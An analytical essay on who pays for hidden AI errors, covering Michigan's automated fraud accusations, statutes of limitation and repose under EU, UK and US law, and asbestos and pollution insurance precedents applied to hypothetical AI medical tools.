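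The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2019) describes what happened to three of the accused. On December 3, 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested the next day, and his former employer confirmed that he had not been working there while he drew benefits. The agency took his tax refunds anyway on June 16, 2015. He sued on September 9, and three weeks later the agency declared its findings void. Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because they went to an online account he had stopped using when he found a job. The agency took his refunds in May 2015. It had been taking part of Karl Williams's wages since at least May 2014. Broe and Williams joined the suit in October 2015.

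A claim against the state for property damage, or notice of one, had to be filed within six months of the event that gave rise to it, and three courts each counted from a different event. The trial court counted from the notice that withdrew the fraud finding, which made the claims timely. The Court of Appeals counted from the original accusation and rejected them all as late. On that view, Bauserman's time ran out on June 3, 2015, 13 days before the agency took any money from him.

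The Supreme Court unanimously counted the time limit from the first seizure. The claimants argued that the state had taken their property without due process (fair notice and a hearing), and the court reasoned that no such violation occurs until the state takes something. By that count, Bauserman and Broe were in time, but Williams was about 11 months late.

The state kept fighting on other grounds until July 2022, when the Michigan Supreme Court held by 4 votes to 3 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that people could claim money damages for such a violation. A $20 million settlement followed in October. According to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval* (2023), it covered only people from whom the agency first collected on or after March 9, 2015. That date is exactly six months before Bauserman sued. About 3,000 people qualified, or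 one in 13 of the wrongly accused. Some of the others may never have lost any money, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap. Those who had lost money earlier could get it back but had no share in the damages. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reported that the judge who gave final approval in January 2024 congratulated the lawyers on "a 100 percent settlement or better" for everyone they could represent.

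People could see the seizures, but not that the system was making the same mistake tens of thousands of times. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the first review in December 2016. By then, the six-month period had run out for anyone whose money the agency had first taken before that June. The lawsuit did not stop the system, because the agency had already ended automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, the month before Bauserman sued, after what Carr describes as years of public criticism.

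### The new EU rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. Its preamble names AI systems and treats their developers as manufacturers, even if customers only access the software through the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market on or after December 9, 2026. The original text applied to products marketed after that date and left those marketed before it under the 1985 directive, so neither covered a product launched that day. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. Member states must put the rules into national law by December 9, 2026. Because a directive binds governments rather than companies, a victim in a country that misses the deadline may have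 to rely on the older national law for a while.

An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the firm's identity. The claim expires ten years after the product went on the market, unless the person has already sued. This ten-year limit becomes 25 years if the person could not sue in time because a personal injury was slow to appear.

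In the preamble, the European Union ties the longer limit to injuries whose symptoms, according to medical evidence, are slow to emerge, such as those caused by asbestos. The ten-year limit probably applies to a patient who became disabled the same week as a scan and learned 11 years later that an AI tool had misread it, because the injury was obvious from the start and only its cause was hidden. Most of the latent AI errors documented so far are of this kind.

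Many of them fall outside the directive. It covers death and personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not trigger liability on their own. A rejected borrower would have to sue under another law, as would most of the people MiDAS accused. The directive also gives manufacturers a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time.

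An update can restart the ten-year period only if it is a "substantial modification." Product safety law may define this term for particular kinds of product. Where it does not, the update must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or raise the risk. A system that changes itself through continuous learning can also meet this test. A developer might avoid a restart by listing planned changes in its first risk assessment, but this would also document their risks.

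The expiry period ends only the no-fault claim. Negligence claims under national law are separate and can last much longer. In Germany, for example, a claim for bodily injury can last up to 30 years after the act that caused it.

### Britain, Michigan, North Carolina and the AI LEAD Act

In England and Wales, no-fault product claims also end after ten years, with no extension for slow diseases or concealment. These claims fall under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers "goods," and it is doubtful whether software supplied on its own qualifies. For personal injury caused by negligence, the claimant has three years from the injury or from learning of it and its cause, whichever is later, with no final cut-off. Negligence claims for other kinds of loss have a final cut-off of 15 years, which does not apply if there was deliberate concealment.

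Michigan is at the other extreme. It allows three years for most injury claims and has no general discovery rule. In 2007 its Supreme Court refused to create one for a woman who did not learn who had killed her mother until 16 years after the murder. The same court later relied on that ruling in a pollution case, *Henry v. The Dow Chemical Co*. The harm the landowners alleged was the presence of dioxin, a toxic chemical, in their soil, so their three years began when the dioxin arrived.

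North Carolina combines its limited discovery rule with statutes of repose. The general limit, which barred the owners' claim in *CTS*, is ten years, but claims over defective products can be brought up to 12 years after the first purchase. The deadline for suing an AI developer there could depend on whether a court treats its system as a product or a service.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for harm from AI systems. As introduced, it would give claimants four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, with no statute of repose. Congress has not passed the bill, which lapses when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

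### One tool, two patients

Suppose a developer puts an AI imaging tool on the market on January 15, 2027, and a hospital buys it that day. The tool reads brain scans and sets the scanner's radiation dose. In 2028 it harms two patients. It misses a stroke in the first, who is disabled within days and blames the stroke. It gives the second far too much radiation, which causes no immediate symptoms. In June 2039 an audit reveals the missed stroke, and the same month doctors find a tumor in the second patient and trace it to the overdose. Both patients want to sue the developer.

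| Law | Stroke patient | Cancer patient |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | Probably not; expired January 2037 | Yes, until June 2042 |
| England and Wales, product liability | No; expired January 2037 | No; expired January 2037 |
| England and Wales, negligence | Yes, until June 2042, if nothing pointed to the tool earlier | Yes, until June 2042 |
| Michigan | No; expired 2031 | Unclear; depends on when the harm occurred |
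| North Carolina | No; probably expired 2031 | Probably, until June 2042, if the exemption for diseases applies |
| AI LEAD Act, if enacted as introduced | Yes, until June 2043 | Yes, until June 2043 |

The stroke patient is worse off in most places, even though the tool's mistake was just as hidden. If the North Carolina court did not treat the tumor as a disease, the cancer patient's 12-year period would have ended in January 2039, five months before the diagnosis.

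Now suppose the developer releases a major update in March 2030, and the tool starts to recommend treatment. This change was not foreseen in the first risk assessment and adds a new danger. Under the directive, the update is a substantial modification, so a new ten-year period begins. The new period does not help the two patients, because the original version hurt them in 2028.

The update does help someone injured later. If the updated tool misses a stroke in 2031 and the patient finds out in June 2039, the claim expires in March 2040, so the patient has nine months to sue instead of the usual three years. If the 2030 update had been minor, the claim would have expired in January 2037, before the patient found out. In Michigan, it would have expired in 2034 regardless of the update.

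### Are cut-offs worth the lost deterrence?

Defenders of a final deadline usually start with the loss of evidence. After 20 years, witnesses have died or forgotten what happened, and a court may have to judge a careful firm by standards that did not exist when it acted. The preamble to the EU directive similarly says that liability without a time limit would be unreasonable because products age and safety standards rise. Old cases are also expensive to reconstruct, and even firms that did nothing wrong have to pay lawyers. Insurers must set prices today for claims that may arrive decades later under different law. Congress accepted a cut-off for claims against makers of small aircraft in 1994.

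The argument for time limits based on deteriorating evidence is weaker for AI than for asbestos, provided the developer keeps the model and its logs. But storage costs money, and without a cut-off a developer would never know when it could safely delete them.

How much a cut-off weakens deterrence depends on when the harm happens. If the harm happens on the day of sale, abolishing a ten-year deadline would raise S only slightly, as the earlier figures showed, and extending it to 25 years would achieve nearly all of that gain. A 25-year limit therefore gives firms a definite end to their liability with almost no loss of deterrence.

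The loss is larger when a product stays in use, because the repose period runs from the sale. If harm occurs six years after the sale, the victim has four years to discover it and sue. At a mean latency of 8 years, S then falls from 0.45 to 0.31, and for harm in the ninth year it falls to 0.11. A developer therefore has less reason each year to fix an old system that people still rely on, unless an update restarts the repose period.

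A cut-off weakens the incentive to take care even more when the harm itself arrives late. Suppose a design error causes a roof to collapse under snow 20 years later. If the firm has a 5% yearly chance of disappearing and discounts the future at the same rate as society, it should expect to pay for about 37% of the damage. A ten-year cut-off reduces that to zero. The case for a longer limit is strongest for errors like this one, but the EU's 25-year limit applies only to personal injuries that are slow to appear, so a homeowner whose roof collapses is still subject to the ten-year limit.

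### People who never find out

Under a true discovery rule, a person who neither knows nor has reason to suspect that an algorithm made a decision is not on notice, so their claim remains open indefinitely. But the claim is of little use to them unless an audit, a leak or a government investigation reveals the facts.

In many areas where AI makes hidden decisions, the right to sue expires sooner than that. Rejected borrowers in the United States generally have five years from the violation to sue under the federal ban on credit discrimination. Earnest stopped using the disputed input in September 2017, so by that count the deadline for the last affected applicants passed in September 2022, almost three years before the public heard about the model. A court might extend the deadline, but in *Rotkiske v. Klemm* (2019) the US Supreme Court refused to read a discovery rule into similar wording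 in a debt collection law. The federal law on consumer reports, which covers some background checks on job applicants, allows two years from discovery but never more than five from the violation.

Job applicants who allege discrimination have even less time, usually 180 or 300 days, to file a complaint with the federal government. Courts generally count from the day applicants learn that they didn't get the job, even if they don't know that software screened them out.

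Disclosure could hurt applicants by starting the limitation period before they have the means to detect an error. This would happen if a court decided that a reasonable applicant would have followed up a line such as "we may use automated tools" on a careers page. News coverage of a settlement could also start the period for people who never read it. Under the EU directive, the period starts only once the claimant also has reason to know of the defect, but the directive does not cover a lost job or loan.

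## Which year's insurance pays: the asbestos cases

A claimant who sues in time still needs someone who can pay, and that is often an insurer. Under an occurrence policy, the insurer covers injury or damage that happens in the policy year, even if the claim arrives decades later. A firm that buys such a policy every year accumulates many of them, often from different insurers and with different limits. When someone brings a claim years after the harm, the parties have to work out which policies apply.

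For an ordinary accident, it is easy to tell which year's policy pays. *Owens-Illinois, Inc. v. United Insurance* (O'Hern, 1994), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision, gives the example of a steam boiler with a defective weld. The weld may be years old, but it hurts nobody until the boiler explodes, and the policy in force that day pays. Lawyers call the event that activates coverage under a policy the trigger.

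Asbestos disease has no single day of injury, because a worker breathes in fibers for years and they scar the lungs gradually. The standard US general liability policy covered "bodily injury, sickness or disease" that occurred during the policy period, but it did not define when a slow disease occurs. A court could in theory hold a hearing in every case to find when the scarring overwhelmed the lungs. According to Keith (1980), in *Insurance Co. of North America v. Forty-Eight Insulations, Inc*, no party wanted this, because it would cost too much in thousands of cases and doctors could hardly ever name the date.

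Owens-Illinois made an asbestos insulation called Kaylo from 1948 to 1958. Aetna insured the company from 1963 to 1977, and other insurers did from 1977 to 1985. Aetna argued that the policy in force when the disease appeared should pay, and for more and more claims that date fell after 1977. The newer insurers replied that coverage depended on when the worker breathed in the fibers, which was before their policies began. If both arguments were right, no insurer covered workers who were exposed before 1977 and became ill afterward.

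### Four trigger theories

Between 1980 and 1984, four federal appeals courts gave four different answers, on similar policy wording.

Forty-Eight Insulations had made asbestos products since 1923 and bought insurance from 1955. By the summer of 1979 it faced more than 1,370 suits. The court in its insurance case, in an opinion by Judge Keith, adopted the exposure theory, under which the injury happens while the worker is breathing in fibers. Medical witnesses agreed that fibers damage lung tissue soon after inhalation, and the policy listed bodily injury separately from disease, so the tissue damage counted as an injury even before disease developed. Keith also reasoned that insurance should match the liability it covers, and the workers were suing because manufacturers had failed to warn them throughout the years of exposure.

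That theory would have helped Eagle-Picher, another asbestos manufacturer, very little, because most of the exposure took place before 1968 and the company had no insurance until then. The First Circuit's *Eagle-Picher Industries, Inc. v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company* (1982) adopted the manifestation theory, under which the injury happens when a doctor could reasonably diagnose the disease. An expert had testified that over 90% of city dwellers have some asbestos-related scarring, and the court thought that few of them would say they had an injury. But when the case came back five years later, Judge Coffin admitted that determining the date when the disease could be diagnosed was "no easy task."

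Keene Corporation had insurance from 1961 to 1980, but from about 1976 insurers stopped selling policies that adequately covered asbestos disease. In *Keene Corporation v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the D.C. Circuit adopted the continuous theory, under which every stage counts as injury, from the first breath of fibers through the undetected development of the disease to its appearance. The court reasoned that firms buy liability insurance for certainty. Counting only exposure would have left Keene unprotected against diseases that were already developing, unknown to anyone, when it took out a policy. If only the disease's appearance counted, insurers could use the first cases to predict the rest and stop selling cover before they arrived.

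The remaining theory, injury in fact, comes from a case about medicines, so it is the closest to AI used in health care. American Home Products faced 54 suits over six drugs, including oral contraceptives and an epilepsy treatment. In every suit, the injury appeared after Liberty Mutual's cover ended in November 1976. Kearse (1984), in *American Home Products Corporation v. Liberty Mutual Insurance Company*, rejected both sides' theories and asked when the drug had actually harmed the patient. That harm counts even if no doctor could have detected it at the time, because the stage of an illness at diagnosis may show that it began earlier. The drawback is that a court has to settle the date for each drug and each type of injury.

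The asbestos cases involved similar wording, and in each the court chose a theory that suited the manufacturer's own insurance history, partly because courts normally resolve unclear wording in favor of the policyholder. O'Hern objected that this leads to a different rule for every firm. O'Hern's example was an office building whose owners had no insurance during the three years when it contained asbestos, had insurance for the next three, and had none in the last three, when workers fell ill. Neither exposure nor manifestation falls in the insured years, although the fibers were doing damage throughout them. New Jersey adopted the continuous theory for asbestos, reasoning that the disease progresses every year.

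Legal scholars also disagreed. *The Insurance Problem in Asbestosis Litigation* argued for the manifestation theory, while Layton's *Manifestation* argued that the *Eagle-Picher* court had misapplied the medical evidence and the rules for reading contracts.

In March 2012, the UK Supreme Court decided which year's insurance pays for mesothelioma, an asbestos cancer, in a group of cases known as the Trigger litigation. The policies covered employers for disease that workers "sustained" or "contracted" during the policy year. Some insurers argued that a worker does not sustain mesothelioma until the tumor develops, decades after the work. By then the employer might have closed, and its later policies might not cover former workers. The court held that both words refer to the time of the exposure that caused the disease. By four votes to one, it also held that the worker did not have to prove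 which year's fibers caused the tumor, only that the employer had wrongly exposed the worker to asbestos in the policy year.

But in Britain, the answer depends on the type of policy. Public liability insurance, which covers injuries to people other than employees, often refers to injury that "occurs" in the policy year. In 2006 the English Court of Appeal decided that, under such a policy, mesothelioma occurs when the tumor starts to grow, about ten years before doctors can diagnose it.

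### Dividing the loss among policies

Once a court knows which policies apply, it has to decide how much each insurer pays. Under the all-sums method, any insurer whose policy is triggered can be required to pay the whole loss, up to the policy's limit, and can then ask the other insurers to contribute. The name comes from the insurer's promise in the policy to pay "all sums" that the policyholder owes. The *Keene* court used this method and let the manufacturer choose which policy would pay. It did not let the manufacturer add together the limits of several years' policies, which is called stacking, so only one policy's limit could apply to each injury.

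Under the pro rata method, each insurer pays in proportion to the years it covered. Suppose a worker breathed in fibers for nine years, and the manufacturer had one insurer for the first three, another for the next three and no insurance for the last three. Under the rule in *Forty-Eight Insulations*, the two insurers and the manufacturer would each pay a third. The policy wording also supports this method, because the policy applies only to injury during the policy period.

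O'Hern found that neither reading settles the question. If a car crash in 1994 leads to paralysis in 1996, the 1994 insurer pays for the paralysis too, so a policy can cover harm that develops after it ends. But the drafters had not meant the words "all sums" to determine how to divide liability for an injury that continues for decades.

In practice, the two methods differ in who pays for the years without insurance. The D.C. Circuit saw no basis for pretending that Keene had insured itself for those years. The *Forty-Eight* court had taken the opposite view a year earlier. It objected that otherwise a manufacturer insured for one year out of 20 would have its legal defense paid in full, just like one that had paid premiums for all 20.

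*Owens-Illinois* adopted pro rata allocation and weighted the shares by the size of each policy, on the theory that a firm buys more insurance when it sees more risk. In the court's example, insurers sell cover of $2 million a year for three years and $3 million a year for the next three. The firm then goes uninsured for three years, when the court puts the risk at $4 million a year. The total is $27 million, so the early insurers pay 6/27 of the loss (22%), the later ones pay 9/27 (33%), and the firm pays 12/27 (44%).

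The court's main reason was that a firm has a stronger incentive to buy insurance if it expects to bear the loss for its uninsured years. This reasoning fails if no insurer will sell the cover, so the court made an exception for years in which a firm could not buy it.

### A dosing tool that harms patients slowly

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to set drug doses for patients in 2025 and 2026. The doses are slightly too high and damage the patients' kidneys, but doctors don't discover the damage until 2034. The developer owes $20 million. It has occurrence policies with a limit of $5 million a year from 2025 to 2028, and from 2029 its insurers exclude AI. To keep the arithmetic simple, each limit caps the insurer's total payment for the year, and there are no deductibles or legal costs.

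| How the court treats the injury | Years that count | Insurers pay | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestation | 2034 | $0 | $20m |
| Exposure | 2025–2026 | up to $10m | at least $10m |
| Continuous, all sums, one limit only | 2025–2034 | $5m | $15m |
| Continuous, all sums, with stacking | 2025–2034 | $20m | $0 |
| Continuous, pro rata over ten years | 2025–2034 | $8m | $12m |
| Continuous, pro rata, uninsurable years left out | 2025–2028 | $20m | $0 |

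Under the exposure theory, the loss falls on two years at $10 million each, and each policy pays only up to its $5 million limit. Under the continuous theory with pro rata allocation, the loss is spread over ten years at $2 million each. The insurers pay for four of those years and the developer pays for six. If the court leaves out the six years when AI cover did not exist, the loss falls on the four insured years at $5 million each, which is exactly the limit of each policy.

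The table has no row for injury in fact because the result depends on when the patients' kidney damage began. If medical evidence shows that it began in early 2027, two policies apply and would pay up to $10 million with stacking, or $5 million pro rata over the eight years from 2027 to 2034. If the damage began in 2030, they would pay nothing. An English court that followed the 2006 decision might look for a similar date.

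The row with one limit assumes the whole loss is a single injury. O'Hern thought the *Keene* court probably meant one limit for each person's claim. Under that reading, if the $20 million consisted of 400 claims of $50,000 each, the developer could assign 100 claims to each of its four policies and recover everything without stacking.

The last two rows of the table reflect a disagreement between New Jersey and New York. In 2018, New Jersey Courts' *Continental Insurance Company v. Honeywell International Inc* kept the exception for years in which a firm could not buy cover. New York's highest court rejected the exception the same year, according to Justia's summary of *Keyspan Gas East Corp. v Munich Reinsurance America, Inc* (2018). On these facts, the developer would recover $20 million under New Jersey's rule and $8 million under New York's.

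The insurers in the Honeywell case also made an argument about incentives. Bendix, whose liabilities Honeywell had taken over, made brake and clutch parts containing asbestos. After April 1987 it could no longer buy excess insurance, the layer above its basic policies, but the business kept using asbestos until 2001. The insurers argued that a manufacturer that keeps selling a product nobody will insure should share the loss, because otherwise it can behave irresponsibly at the expense of its earlier insurers. The court refused to make Honeywell share the loss, because every claimant at issue had first inhaled asbestos before the cover became unavailable.

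The developer of the dosing tool would not necessarily lose its cover for the patients of 2025 and 2026 by continuing to sell the tool after 2028. But a patient who first used the tool in 2029 suffered no injury in an insured year, so the developer would pay that patient's claim itself. The developer therefore still has a reason to withdraw a doubtful tool once its insurance runs out. It would also have to show that it could not buy cover. If an insurer was offering AI cover in 2029, even at a high price, a New Jersey court might treat the missing insurance as the developer's choice.

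### Which AI errors these policies cover

Few of the latent AI errors documented so far would lead to a dispute like this one, because most of them involve neither bodily injury nor property damage. The United policy in *Owens-Illinois* defined property damage as physical injury to tangible property or its destruction, including the resulting loss of use. A borrower who pays a higher interest rate has suffered no such damage, nor has an applicant who never gets an interview. The people whom Michigan's automated system wrongly accused of fraud lost wages and tax refunds, but lost money is not property damage under this definition. Since 2001, standard US policy wording has also excluded electronic data from tangible property, so a hidden software error that corrupts a customer's records would probably not count as property damage either. Firms usually insure such losses under other policies,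 most of which cover claims made during the policy year rather than injuries that happened in it.

Medical errors are a better fit, but many are easy to date. Suppose a tool misses a case of sepsis in 2025 and an audit reveals the mistake in 2034. The patient became seriously ill within days, and only the cause stayed hidden. All four theories put the injury in 2025, since doctors could have diagnosed the illness then, so the 2025 policy should pay. For this kind of error, occurrence insurance works well even after a long delay.

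An AI error built into a building or a machine is like the bad weld in the boiler. If a faulty drawing from 2025 causes a roof to collapse in 2045, the damage happens in 2045, so the policies the designer held in 2025 do not pay, and the 2045 policy may exclude AI. The designer cannot know in 2025 whether it will have any insurance for such a loss. This gives it more reason to check the drawing, if it expects to still be in business and able to pay.

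That leaves injuries that build up slowly, such as kidney damage from repeated small overdoses. Psychological harm from years of talking to a chatbot could raise the same problem, and US courts also disagree about whether mental distress without physical symptoms counts as bodily injury. In the asbestos cases, courts could rely on decades of research into what the fibers do to lungs. No comparable evidence exists yet for most slow harms from AI, and without it a court would struggle to tell whether an injury progressed every year or began shortly before the diagnosis.

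### One bad model, one occurrence or thousands

Policies often set their limits and deductibles per "occurrence," meaning the accident or repeated exposure that causes the injury. Owens-Illinois had to pay the first $250,000 of each occurrence. Its insurers argued that the deductible applied to every claim. Most claims were for less than $250,000, so the insurers would have paid almost nothing. The New Jersey courts treated the making and selling of Kaylo as one occurrence, so the company paid a single deductible in each policy period.

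In 2007, by contrast, New York's highest court treated each person's exposure to asbestos as a separate occurrence in a case about General Electric's turbines. But the number of occurrences can depend on the policy and the site. The law firm Simpson Thacher described a trial ruling on the asbestos contractor Keasbey that treated all claims from one nuclear power plant as a single occurrence.

Policyholders do not always want asbestos claims counted the same way. In New York State Courts' *American Home v Port Authority* (2017), the Port Authority, which built the World Trade Center, argued that asbestos claims from the site should not be counted as one occurrence.

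For example, suppose the dosing tool again leads to 400 claims of $50,000 each, and each policy has a deductible of $250,000 per occurrence. If the faulty model counts as one occurrence, the developer pays at most four deductibles, or $1 million. If each patient counts as a separate occurrence, no claim reaches $250,000 and the insurers pay nothing.

Suppose instead that four patients each have a $5 million claim from 2025, and that the 2025 policy pays up to $5 million per occurrence with no cap on the year's total. Leaving deductibles aside, the insurer would pay $5 million if the claims counted as one occurrence and $20 million if they counted as four.

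Many policies cap the total the insurer will pay for the year. This cap, called an aggregate limit, can matter more than the number of occurrences. Insurers paid more than $110 million under Keasbey's policies, exhausting the aggregate limits, according to New York State Courts' *Continental Cas. Co. v Employers Ins. Co. of Wausau*. Lawyers for about 20,000 claimants then said they would rely on a different part of the policies, which had no aggregate limit.

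AI makes the counting harder because the product changes over time and can differ between hospitals. Kaylo was much the same in every building, but two hospitals may run the same model with different alert thresholds. A court could treat the model as one cause however many hospitals use it, or it could separately count each major version or each hospital that changed the settings. A developer cannot predict which count a court would choose. The developer also cannot know beforehand which count it would prefer, since that depends on how many people its tool hurts and how badly.

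### When the developer knew

The policies in *Owens-Illinois* covered only injury that the policyholder neither expected nor intended. The D.C. Circuit likewise limited Keene's protection to injuries the company could not have known about when it bought the policy. Standard US policies now expressly rule out coverage for the continuation of an injury the policyholder knew about before the policy began.

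Suppose that in December 2026 the developer learns that its tool has damaged some patients' kidneys. It withdraws the tool and renews its insurance for 2027 and 2028. Those two policies will probably not cover the continuing damage. If they don't, the insurers' payment falls from $20 million to $10 million with stacking, and from $8 million to $4 million with pro rata over ten years. If the developer hides what it knows when it renews, it risks losing the new policies altogether. The Owens-Illinois case in New Jersey included a similar dispute over whether the company's officers had failed to disclose the asbestos risk to their insurers.

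A developer whose test shows that the tool can overdose patients may not know that it has injured anyone, so the wording on continuing injuries may not bar coverage under the later policies. But the more serious the flaw and the longer the developer leaves the tool in use, the more easily an insurer can argue that the developer expected the injuries.

### What the disputes cost

The rating agency AM Best estimated in 2017 that asbestos would eventually cost US insurers about $100 billion. Disputes over coverage held up some of that money for years. By 1991 Owens-Illinois had settled 43,000 injury suits, had more than 90,000 pending and was receiving another 1,700 a month. It had spent over $95 million on injury claims that no insurer had reimbursed. It had sued its insurers in 1984, and ten years later the New Jersey Supreme Court sent the case back for an expert to work out how to divide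 the costs.

Later disputes were not much quicker. According to the Delaware Superior Court, a coverage case over asbestos claims against Shook & Fletcher began in Alabama in 1993, and the court there did not choose the exposure theory until 1999. The Honeywell dispute began in 2000 and reached its final ruling in 2018. By then, Bendix and its successors had received about 147,000 claims, and their insurers had paid more than $1 billion.

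O'Hern quoted an estimate given to Congress that insurers and policyholders were spending about $500 million a year suing each other, though this seems to refer to environmental claims. Data in the *Owens-Illinois* case suggested that in some years defending the asbestos suits cost more than was paid to the plaintiffs.

The *Continental v. Honeywell* dispute also shows how little the parties to a policy can know at the start. Some of the policies dated from 1977 to 1983, when Bendix had its headquarters in Michigan, but the court applied New Jersey law, largely because Honeywell was based there. The court acknowledged that nobody could have expected this when the insurers issued the policies. *The Long-Tail Liability Revolution* explains that this body of law took decades to develop because judges made it case by case.

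### Uncertain cover at the time of deployment

The developer of the dosing tool must decide in 2025 how much to test the tool, without knowing which row of the table will apply. Suppose the chance of the $20 million loss is 1 in 100, and a $30,000 test on past patient records would remove the risk. The expected harm without the test is $200,000, so the test is worthwhile.

| Rule the court will apply | Developer's expected cost | 2025 insurer's expected cost |
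|---|---|---|
| Manifestation | $200,000 | $0 |
| Continuous, pro rata over ten years | $120,000 | $20,000 |
| Continuous, all sums, with stacking | $0 | $50,000 |

If the developer thinks these three outcomes are equally likely, its expected cost is about $107,000. But the payment is nine years away. With the earlier figures of an 8% discount rate and a 5% yearly chance of disappearing, only 31% of that amount, or about $33,000, counts in its decision today. That is just enough for the developer to run the test. It would skip the test if it thought full cover was a little more likely than the other outcomes.

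The 2025 insurer could require the test or offer a lower premium in return for it. That insurer's expected cost averages about $23,000 before discounting, less than the price of the test. The insurers of 2026, 2027 and 2028 would benefit too, but the developer may not have chosen them yet. If all four knew they would have to pay in full, the test would save them a combined $200,000.

The incentive to take care therefore remains when the trigger is uncertain, but the uncertainty can lead the developer and the insurer each to expect the other to bear most of the loss. O'Hern similarly argued that under the manifestation theory, insurers escape responsibility for the early years and so have less reason to monitor the risk then, when care could still prevent the harm.

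Clearer wording could help. An AI policy could state which date counts for a slow injury and how insurers from different years should share the cost. But courts do not always give a clause the effect its drafters wanted. In *Spaulding Composites Co. v. Aetna Cas. and Surety Co* (Long, 2003), an insurer invoked a clause to restrict nine years of cover to a single limit. New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce the clause because it conflicted with pro rata allocation. In 2016 New York's highest court enforced similar clauses and concluded from them that the insurers owed all sums.

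## How insurers withdrew from late claims: pollution, claims-made policies and AI exclusions

An insurer can change the terms of the policies it sells next year, but not those of occurrence policies it has already sold. US insurers changed their terms for pollution in the early 1970s and again in 1986, and many began to do the same for AI in 2026.

### The "sudden and accidental" clause

Until 1970 the standard US general liability policy did not mention pollution. A factory whose waste damaged a neighbor's land could claim on its insurance, as long as it had neither expected nor intended the damage. Insurers began adding a pollution exclusion in 1970, and it became part of the standard form in 1973. The exclusion removed cover for releases of pollutants unless they were "sudden and accidental." A burst tank was plainly still covered, but the clause did not define "sudden," so it was unclear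 whether the policy covered a tank that had leaked unnoticed for years.

The question became expensive after December 1980, when Congress passed the Superfund law. The law makes past and present owners of a contaminated site, and the firms that sent waste there, pay to clean it up. They are liable even if they were careful, and a single firm may have to pay the whole bill. Courts also applied the law to waste that firms had dumped legally decades earlier. Neither a company that buried solvents in 1958 nor the insurer that set its premium that year could have foreseen this liability. Companies searched their archives for old policies, especially those from before 1970, which had no pollution exclusion.

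State courts split over the word "sudden." Henry Claussen, the policyholder in *Claussen v. Aetna* (1989), had let the city of Jacksonville, Florida, use his land as a landfill until 1977. In 1985 the Environmental Protection Agency found that hazardous substances were escaping from it. The insurer argued that a release lasting years could not be sudden. The Georgia Supreme Court answered that "sudden" can also mean "unexpected," as in "Suddenly, it's spring." Because the word was unclear, the court read it in Claussen's favor.

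The Michigan Supreme Court decided the opposite in *Upjohn v. New Hampshire Insurance* (1991). A chemical had leaked for weeks from an underground tank at a plant owned by the drug company Upjohn. The court held that a sudden release must be immediate and unexpected. It added that Upjohn could not call the leak unexpected, because its staff had recorded the falling level in the tank. An insurer could make the same argument about an AI developer whose monitoring data showed a model getting worse, even if nobody had looked at the data.

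New Jersey's Supreme Court took a third approach in *Morton International v. General Accident* (1993). It agreed with insurers that "sudden" means abrupt but refused to enforce the clause as written, because in 1970 the insurance industry had told state regulators that the clause merely clarified existing cover, and regulators had approved it without requiring lower premiums. The court applied the exclusion only to firms that had deliberately released a known pollutant. Morton still lost the case on other grounds.

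The research institute RAND estimated in 1992 that insurers had spent $470 million on hazardous waste sites in 1989. At the four insurers it studied, 88% of spending from 1986 to 1989 went to lawyers and other transaction costs, and 12% to paying claims. About two-fifths of their total spending went to coverage disputes with policyholders. If that share held across the industry, insurers spent about $190 million on coverage disputes in 1989.

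In 1986 a new standard form dropped the "sudden and accidental" exception. It excluded nearly all injury and damage from pollutants, however quickly they escaped, and the cost of government-ordered cleanups. Insurers still had to pay under the old policies, and some cases over the 1970s wording lasted into the 2000s.

### Why insurers left in 1985 and 1986

Insurers also pulled back from many other risks in those years. In some states in 1986, nurse-midwives, day-care centers and bars could not buy liability insurance at any price for months at a time. A year later, Abraham weighed the competing explanations in *Making Sense of the Liability Insurance Crisis*.

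One cause of the higher premiums was falling interest rates. An insurer invests premiums until it has to pay claims, so it charges more when returns fall. In lines such as medical malpractice, insurers paid the average claim six to eight years after selling the policy. Abraham calculated that losing three to five percentage points of return a year over that period could raise premiums by at most about 50%, but actual increases were often much larger.

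Abraham doubted another explanation, collusion, partly because a cartel would be unlikely to refuse buyers willing to pay very high prices. This objection is stronger against price-fixing than against an agreement on policy wording. In 1988 a group of states began suing insurers and reinsurers (the firms that insure insurers), alleging they had conspired to restrict the standard form, including its pollution cover. The US Supreme Court let most of the case proceed in 1993, and the parties later settled.

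Abraham's preferred explanation was that insurers had lost confidence that they could predict what they would owe. Scientists could often trace a disease to a chemical well enough for a court to impose liability, but they could not forecast how many people would fall ill, which an insurer needs to know to set a price. Latent AI errors create the same imbalance, because auditors in 2035 may identify every victim of a flaw that an insurer did not know about when it set a premium in 2027.

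### How a claims-made policy works

A claims-made policy shifts much of this uncertainty to the policyholder. By the end of the policy year, the insurer knows about most of the claims it must pay for that year, and it can raise its price or withdraw before the next claims arrive. US malpractice insurers moved to claims-made policies in the 1970s. Most businesses still buy occurrence policies for general liability, but two kinds of insurance that matter a great deal for AI are usually claims-made, according to the insurance lawyer David Halbreich in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?*. Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance covers mistakes in a firm's professional or technology services, and directors and officers (D&O) insurance covers wrongful acts by its leaders.

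The retroactive date sets how far back the cover goes. If the date is January 1, 2025, the insurer pays for errors made since then, provided the claim arrives during the policy year. A new insurer often sets the date at the start of its own cover. Halbreich says policyholders can often negotiate an earlier date, from when another insurer covered them.

Most claims-made policies last a year, so a firm has to keep renewing to stay covered for its old errors. At renewal, the insurer can add an exclusion, which then applies to every later claim, including claims about errors made years earlier. But an exclusion added to an occurrence policy in 2029 does not affect coverage for an injury that happened in 2025. For a firm worried about latent errors, this may be the most important difference between the two types of policy.

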